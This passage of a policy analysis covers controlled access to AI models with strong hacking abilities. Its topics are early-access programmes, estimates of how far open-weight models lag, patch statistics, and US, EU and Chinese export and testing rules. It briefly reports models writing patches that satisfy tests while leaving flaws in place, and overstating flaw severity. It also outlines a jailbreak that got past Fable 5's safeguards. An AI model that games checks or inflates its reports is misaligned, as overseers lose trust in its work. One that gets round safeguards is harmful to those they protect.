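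Filtering suits subjects that are narrow and rarely needed elsewhere. Hacking is a poor candidate, because attacking a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. A model that had learned nothing about security flaws would be useless to Hugging Face's investigators. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that are already public.

Tamper resistance aims to keep safeguards working when somebody alters the weights. A related method, machine unlearning, tries to erase particular knowledge after training. Özcan and colleagues report criticisms that these methods can weaken useful abilities and that determined people can get round them, but consider it too early to give up on either. A developer should still be careful about relying on a new method, because it has to withstand every technique that people invent after the release, and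 the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

Modular training may offer a compromise. It aims to store a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject in a separate part, which the developer can remove before publishing the rest. A laboratory with permission could use the complete model while everyone else downloaded the reduced one. Amodei calls research on this by Anthropic and the company AE Studio promising. The method's usefulness depends on how cleanly the knowledge separates, since a capable model may be able to use ordinary biology or programming knowledge to work out some of what was removed.

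Companies also publish separate filters that others can attach to open models. Mistral, a French developer, released one called Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Such a filter helps a school or a hosting company that wants a safer service, but an attacker will leave it out.

None of these methods can make the models already in circulation safer, so protection against their misuse has to come from outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, and the check works the same way whether the customer used a downloaded model, a hosted one or a textbook.

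## Giving selected organisations access first

Companies that sell DNA need time to introduce new checks, and hospitals need time to replace vulnerable equipment. A developer can give them more time by letting defenders use a dangerous model some months before everyone else. Early access also tests premise 6 of the argument from hands-on use, that no narrower access would yield the same expertise as wide availability. The best-documented attempts are in cybersecurity.

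### From fifty partners to an application form

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it would give access to eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

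On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them mainly for the damage an attack on them could do. For most, it thought an attack could affect more than 100 million people. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

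In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sent risky questions to an older model, while participants in the restricted programme could upgrade to Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative, so they would also block some legitimate security work. That may explain how Anthropic could release the model so soon, since a filter that blocks too much is easier to build than a precise one. But Anthropic had not published a standard for the safeguards, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was ready for the next stage.

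In August Anthropic let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they couldn't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a criminal can't steer the model towards building an attack.

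Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for direct access at three levels, which Anthropic calls tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | What applicants must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity, secure accounts, a description of the work | Two days |
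| Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, building exploits | Also staff background checks and proof of skill or standing, such as certificates | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on power grids, bank transfer systems and similar targets | Also permission to test such systems, and a reason why Red Team access is not enough | None |

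Anthropic relies partly on applicants' own statements about several of the security measures. It also relies on records of how they use the model, although it exempts some customers from data retention.

OpenAI expanded access to large numbers of users more quickly. It opened its programme for cyber defenders in February with automated identity checks. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it was expanding the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It was also offering the most thoroughly vetted ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests.

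The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work and is open to individuals who verify their identity and use a physical security key. Red also covers authorised attacks and includes specialised models, but is open only to organisations. For Blue users, OpenAI keeps its ordinary safeguards on its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas even Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires separate approval even within Red. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that it went first to a small number of customers.

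### How much time defenders get

The benefit of early access depends on how long the lead lasts. AISI, the British institute, describes this interval as preparation time, in which defenders can act on what the best closed models can do before equally capable models without the same safeguards become available to anyone. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of the interval for hacking.

AISI's main test had 70 tasks on specific skills, such as finding a flaw or taking apart a compiled program. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five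 months older.

The second test used simulated company networks, including the one in the Kimi K3 test. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that had not been among the best seven months before. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

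Taken together, the tests put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 2% as much. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

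AISI says that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't tune its setup to maximise their performance. The networks had no defenders, and the results don't apply to other dangers such as biology. AISI also warned that the gap couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Z.ai largely settled that question about 28 August, when it published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had come close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first downloadable one appeared less than three months later. Organisations that Anthropic admitted earlier had more time to prepare.

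| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Time before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | 143 days |
| 2 June | About 150 more | At most 87 days |
| 21 August | Business customers, for scans only | 7 days |
| 6 October | Approved applicants | None (39 days late) |

Some of the first partners had started several weeks before the announcement, so their lead was longer. A small security firm that joined in October had no lead, although by then it could also use GLM-5.3 for its defence.

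### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called this interval an "adaptation buffer" and argued that governments should plan around it. The most advanced model keeps getting more expensive to build, but any given ability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but it can't permanently keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

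She proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can use limited restrictions, such as keeping the strongest models private for a time, to delay the spread of a new ability. Forecasters can also identify a dangerous ability before it arrives, so that people start preparing earlier. The second way deserves more attention than it gets, because it doesn't require denying anyone access. For example, a hospital could have started improving its backups in 2025 without using Mythos.

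Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances very fast, several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument supports giving defenders a head start, but not keeping a model restricted after equivalents are freely available.

### Whether defenders used the time

Before a newly discovered software flaw stops being a danger, defenders have to confirm that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write and release a fix, called a patch, which everyone who runs the software has to install. AI has made finding flaws much faster than these later steps.

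Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026) quoted the early figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. The September row uses figures that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, took from Anthropic's pages for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
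|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Between May and September, maintainers received about 45 reports and patched about 21 flaws a week. Over the next two months, reports rose to roughly 350 a week, while patches rose only to about 26. Some of the recent reports will lead to patches later, but so far maintainers have not been able to speed up much. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, they had patched fewer than one in five of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws its models had found.

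Other counts of patched flaws are lower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. By 2 November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed another 4,866 as reported. The total of 5,083 nearly matches Anthropic's own figure of 5,087, so the two sources differ only in the number of patches. Garrity noticed the same mismatch in September, and neither company has explained it. Depending on the source, between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws had a patch.

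VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure". That is too harsh a verdict on the whole project because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the ledger covers only the open-source part. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw in its own products, the repair never appears there. Those companies also have paid engineers and control their own code, so they have probably repaired a larger share of their flaws than volunteers have, but outsiders can't check.

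The quality of the reports matters too, since each false alarm takes up a maintainer's time. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports, and of the first 25 he decided on, he rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Both results can be correct, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 reports to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at their request. Claude also overstates how serious flaws are. In September it rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

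Maintainers may need other things more than access to a stronger model. The news site CyberScoop reported in June that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an Anthropic product that then ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model anyone could buy. That is over three times Anthropic's open-source count after seven months. The comparison is rough because the customers' flaws may have been easier, but people who own the code can approve a repair immediately.

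AI can also write patches, but it did not do so reliably in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used vetted accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic to test two models on six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only one route, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models probably do better, but an organisation still needs engineers who can recognise an incomplete patch.

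### Organisations outside the programmes

Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access to Mythos from the start, but in June Anthropic was still working on a formal programme for other applicants. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. All eleven outside partners named at the launch were American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. A security company with early access could build products that its competitors couldn't match.

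The best-documented complaint came from Europe. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access when a US government order suspended Mythos 5 in June, while Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept the older preview version. The European Commission responded that such controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The danger of misuse does not easily justify giving an agency that helps protect 27 countries less access than some private companies.

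The October tiers removed much of the problem for people who only defend systems. An independent researcher can now apply with a passport and expect an answer in two days. Access for offensive work remains harder to get. Neither company lets individuals apply for its Red tier. To join Anthropic's, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a year's registration as a business. A bank in Frankfurt that wants to test an interbank payment system would probably need the Specialized tier, where the US government helps review every application. European regulators may reasonably dislike that, even if every application succeeds.

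Many small organisations will never apply because they have nobody to do the work. A dental clinic depends on the company that looks after its computers, and that company needs separate approval from Anthropic before it may use the model for clients. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* describes subsidised access for non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. The subsidy helps a charity that already has a security team, but not one that would first have to hire somebody.

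### Who examines the models

An outside evaluator needs API access, a large budget and a version of the model that doesn't change during testing. AISI's 70 tasks, with five attempts at each, required 350 runs per model and allowed up to 875 million tokens, which an evaluator can manage only through an API, not a chat page. The evaluator also needs one copy of the model with the safeguards off, to measure what it can do, and another with them on, to find out how easily people can defeat them.

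Programmes for defenders don't provide all of this. Anthropic forbids requests with a stated malicious purpose in every tier, but CAISI, the American institute, used such requests to test whether GLM-5.2 would refuse. An evaluator therefore needs a separate agreement that permits attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI gave both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards. A regulator would want more, including the developer's own test results, records of misuse and the right to publish without the developer's consent.

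Selective access lets developers choose their own examiners. A developer could favour evaluators it expects to be lenient. Even if it doesn't, an institute that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism. OpenAI says it wants clear, objective criteria for its defenders' programme and doesn't think anyone should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. Yet OpenAI decides each application, and one of its criteria, the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", leaves a lot to its judgement. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run work like Glasswing. Such a body could also choose the examiners. In the meantime, a public list of refused applications would help.

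Publishing evidence makes outsiders less dependent on access. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses his complaint. For each entry Anthropic first publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the flaw, and reveals the details later. If it altered them in between, the hash would no longer match. Garrity wrote three critical reviews of the ledger without a Mythos account. But he could check only what Anthropic had entered, and in November the ledger covered 7,349 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings.

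### What selected users can learn

Restricting access to Mythos deprives most institutions of very little expertise. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model and is on general sale, so a council clerk who wants operating skill, or a hospital that wants to know whether AI can draft its letters, can learn as much from Fable. To that extent premise 6 is wrong, because society can restrict the dangerous uses of a model and still let people learn from the rest.

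Security teams need the restricted version to learn whether it suits their work, because the safeguards on Fable block much of what they would try. Vetted access gives them hands-on experience with it. Customers who receive only a list of flaws and patches learn much less. They find out whether a patch works, but they can't see what the model tried or have it recheck the part of the system that worries them.

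Vetted access can also make a few institutes very good at evaluating models. But it can't replace downloadable weights for research on how models work internally, and a handful of institutes won't test every use that matters. For example, a hospital can't learn anything about missing medicines from AISI's hacking tests.

The main difficulty is the number of people who need the experience. In June, when its programme had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme's members can repair widely used software for everyone, but somebody who works on a clinic's own network has to discover that its X-ray machine is connected to the internet with the factory password.

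## How governments have restricted or promoted access

Developers made most of the access decisions described so far, but governments can overrule them. In June 2026 the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using, and in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A government can regulate the publication of model weights, the sale of a hosted service, the transfer of technology abroad, or the use of a model. Each kind of rule keeps different people from experimenting, and a rule aimed at foreigners can also cut off domestic users, such as a hospital in Ohio.

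### Publishing weights

A government can prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights only if it acts before the upload and the developer fears its penalties. After the upload, it can still impose legal duties on the websites that distribute the model and the companies that host it.

The US government has considered restricting open model weights and decided against it. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden asked for a review of the issue, which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration delivered in July 2024. The review found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be justified. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and keep the ability to act later.

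President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration was even more favourable to open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to publish their models and promised a supportive environment. It proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to buy computing power, expanding a national research computing programme, and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models.

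Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict users above a certain size, so GLM-5.3 would probably not qualify for the exemption because its licence has a special clause for large hosting firms.

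The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for a model that uses all its weights on every token is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 32 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of the limit. Above the limit, developers must test the model against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

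A developer can calculate this number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Post-training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and distillation can also add abilities with little compute. The Commission can therefore designate models even if they fall below the limit.

The Commission has had power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. The EU moved to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, but did not change this timetable. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but this works much better for hosted models than for those people have already downloaded.

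The EU's AI Act hardly restricts a hospital that wants to try an open model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, even a hospital that fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The greater danger for European users is that developers will not offer them their models. In 2024, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images did not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use them.

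### Offering a hosted service

A hosted model is much easier to control because one company can switch it off for everyone. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on testing such models before release. He had postponed signing a broader version on 21 May because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

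The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, so those partners, including defenders of critical infrastructure, start later. If open-weight rivals are four to seven months behind and keep working at the same pace, a full 30-day review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of the defenders' preparation time.

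Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be used as authority for compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement voluntary in form but noted how much government administration it created. The clause also did not affect other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them to require a licence.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. *How Export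 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. American hospitals also lost access to Fable 5, though they could still use Anthropic's older models.

The letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the concern came from research at Amazon. Anthropic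 had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and the company's promise to work on standards for releases. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the approval also covered the organisations' foreign employees. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned gradually, and Mythos 5 went first to American organisations.

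The White House presented its framework for voluntary testing to AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models. The Chinese state news agency's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) reports that people familiar with the framework also told American media that such models might face review if their abilities increased sharply.

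This exemption is hard to justify if the concern is a mistaken release, because the government tests models that developers can still repair or withdraw but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A practical defence is that the most capable open-weight models come from China, whose developers have no reason to volunteer for testing. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an industry adviser who said the framework was never the right tool for them. This defence does not cover American developers of open models, who could take part as easily as Anthropic or OpenAI.

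The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers who weren't at the meeting didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. A hospital that wants early access can't tell whether it might qualify.

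### Moving technology abroad

Export controls apply when something crosses a border. A file of weights sent from California to Frankfurt plainly does, but it is less clear what crosses when a user in Frankfurt asks a question and a computer in Virginia answers it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this problem. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", but a customer of Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had said that potential access to technology was not a release.

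The government could reply that customers can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the law does not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is good but not decisive, because distillation may be much cheaper than rebuilding a large program by hand.

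The department also made an odd choice of rule, citing one on military intelligence in certain countries but applying it to foreigners from everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends private letters requiring licences for chip exports to China, but had never sent one so broad. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, raised the same concern about a major new use of export law. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the order.

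Published weights are legally safer, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not for published ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The United States has therefore used export law against a hosted model with strong safeguards, while largely exempting models that anyone can download and alter.

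China's draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The commerce ministry explained how it would treat the restricted technologies in an interview carried by state television, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How restricted AI technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
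| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other installation abroad | Export licence |

Technology already made public through open releases or academic papers would stay off China's export-control list. The ministry would ban the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI that helps people find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can both find flaws and write attacks, and the ministry's explanation doesn't make clear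 whether publishing its successor would fall under the ban, the restriction or neither.

From 16 October until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies and decide for themselves whether a model falls under the rules. DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax had registered by 23 October. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The founder of an AI start-up told its reporters that smaller companies had previously held back because they had to guess where the limits were.

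The draft would change little for most foreign users. A clinic in Nairobi, for example, could keep using DeepSeek's API or download a model that is already public. It might have to wait for a licence if it wanted a Chinese company to install an unpublished model on the clinic's servers. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants to control how the technology leaves the country rather than stop it. But registration would also give the government advance notice of releases, which would make it easier to block one later.

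### Using a model

Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting round the block increased. In January 2025 the same authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot. This protected users who might have sent personal data to China, but people could still download the company's weights from Hugging Face and run the model privately.

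Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the American government had not put the developers of Chinese models on the Entity List over distillation. American exporters need a licence to supply organisations on this list. Listing Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, would restrict what it could buy, but would not by itself forbid an American company to run the model. Zhou describes procurement bans, which keep a model out of government offices, as part of Washington's narrower response.

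A general ban on Chinese models would be far more disruptive than a procurement ban, because those models dominate American companies' spending on open models. Supporters of a general ban worry about hidden flaws, dependence on a rival country and rewarding companies that copied American models. A procurement ban addresses hidden flaws where they matter most, in offices that handle secrets. A general ban would mostly stop legitimate businesses, which, as Amodei argued, are unlikely to misuse a model.

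### Enforceability

Opponents of restrictions argue that limits on releasing model weights don't work, because a rule in one country only changes where people get their models. If the United States had banned open releases in 2025, criminals could still have downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Chinese legal scholars quoted by Cheung and Wang think the United States has no good legal way to stop Chinese models from spreading.

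A government could still affect the many users who rely on a hosting company by requiring hosts to keep filters on and watch for abuse. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing such large models changes little for China's security because so few people can run them at scale. But an attacker may need only one compressed copy, so rules for hosts would catch careless criminals more often than well-prepared ones.

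Joint rules would work better, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would still need to agree on which tests to use and what result should stop a release.

### Free speech

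In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption programs, and people who wanted to publish their code sued. A federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer who wants to publish model weights could similarly argue that researchers learn from them.

The comparison is weaker for weights than for source code, because a programmer can read code and follow its reasoning, but nobody can read 753 billion numbers. Weights also do something when a computer runs them, and courts often let the government regulate what a product does even if it also expresses ideas. But researchers learn from weights, and a complete ban on publication would also stop them. A court would probably be more willing to uphold a rule limited to models that tests have shown to be seriously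 dangerous than one that applied to all weights.

Users of a hosted model may have a separate claim because they receive text. Legion Legaltech argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from many restrictions. Harvard Law Review finds the argument plausible but notes that this protection is part of the sanctions statute, while the Commerce Department acted under export law.

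### Sovereignty

A government that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't fully inspect the model and may lose access at any time. Chinese scholars quoted by Cheung and Wang argue that a domestic closed model solves the first two problems but not the third, because the owner can still cut off the service. A government that holds the model's weights avoids all three.

The June order also made this argument more convincing outside China. The EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of a decision in Washington that it could neither see nor appeal. A careful public office in Europe might now keep a tested open-weight model in reserve, even if it prefers a better hosted model for daily work. Foreign customers' distrust also affects what developers publish. An executive at Z.ai said the company has to be open to enter the American market because people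 there won't accept its API.

A country that has a model's weights may still depend on others for chips and for the next model. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to accept Chinese technical standards too, which he regards as an advantage for China. A country could reduce that influence by using models from several developers and training enough of its own experts to switch between them.

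### Who has to prove what

The June order required Anthropic to satisfy the government but did not specify what evidence would be enough. Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The voluntary framework has a similar weakness. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers can do little to contest a designation when the tests are classified and the order sets no standard for the decision.

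Secrecy is easier to justify in an emergency. If somebody had found a simple way to unlock all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, a public explanation would have helped criminals use it. In such a case, a government could act first and give its evidence to a court or an independent panel within a few days. If it failed to do so, the order would end automatically. Customers could then lose a model on weak evidence for a week, but not indefinitely.

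For ordinary releases, the number of models a rule covers can matter as much as who has to prove what. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, four of them dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 5% of harmless ones. It would fail:

dangerous models: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

harmless models: 196 × 0.05 = 9.8

Nearly three quarters of the failures would be harmless models. If the rule covered only the 20 most capable models, including all four dangerous ones, the test would still catch 3.6 dangerous models on average but wrongly fail only 0.8 harmless ones. The figures are invented, but they show why Amodei's exemption for less capable models matters so much to universities and start-ups. The exemption has to depend on what models can do and not only on their size, or a small, dangerous model will be exempt.

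### Comparing the proposals

Mandatory testing is one of four main proposals for what governments should do next. They differ in whom they help and are partly compatible.

| Proposal | What it would change | Who gains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Capable models, open or closed, need tests before release | People whom misuse would harm | Foreign developers may ignore it |
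| Safe harbour | Open developers who test and document their models are not liable for others' misuse | Small developers and universities | Developers may do only the minimum |
| Tiered release | Rules become stricter as a model becomes more dangerous | Users of ordinary open models | Somebody has to assign the tiers |
| Public computing | The state pays for machines and staff | Researchers and small public bodies | It doesn't limit dangerous releases |

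A safe harbour would remove a worry for a university that publishes a small model and can't afford a lawsuit. The required tests would have to be updated as models advance, because a checklist written before GLM-5.3 could have given a developer legal protection for publishing a much more dangerous model. The protection should also end if the developer knew about a serious danger and hid it. The EU's exemption for open models is narrower, since it removes some paperwork but doesn't protect developers from claims for damages.

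Chinese scholars have described tiered release in the most detail. At a court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers: registration for basic open technology, a security assessment and export controls for frontier technology, and little or no open release for technology central to national security. The automatic licences and outright bans in the October draft reflect some of the same ideas. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any that could help people find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, that would rule out almost every good programming model. A workable tier needs to be defined by a measured level of ability, such as completing a simulated attack without help, and that level has to rise as defences improve.

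Public computing is the only one of the four measures that directly helps people gain experience. An early example was the French supercomputer time used to train BLOOM. The American research programme that would be expanded under the AI Action Plan gives scientists computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. The same approach could help councils and clinics if they were able to test models on real files under the right privacy rules. They would also need staff to design the tests and check the results, so a programme that pays only for chips would not help most of them.
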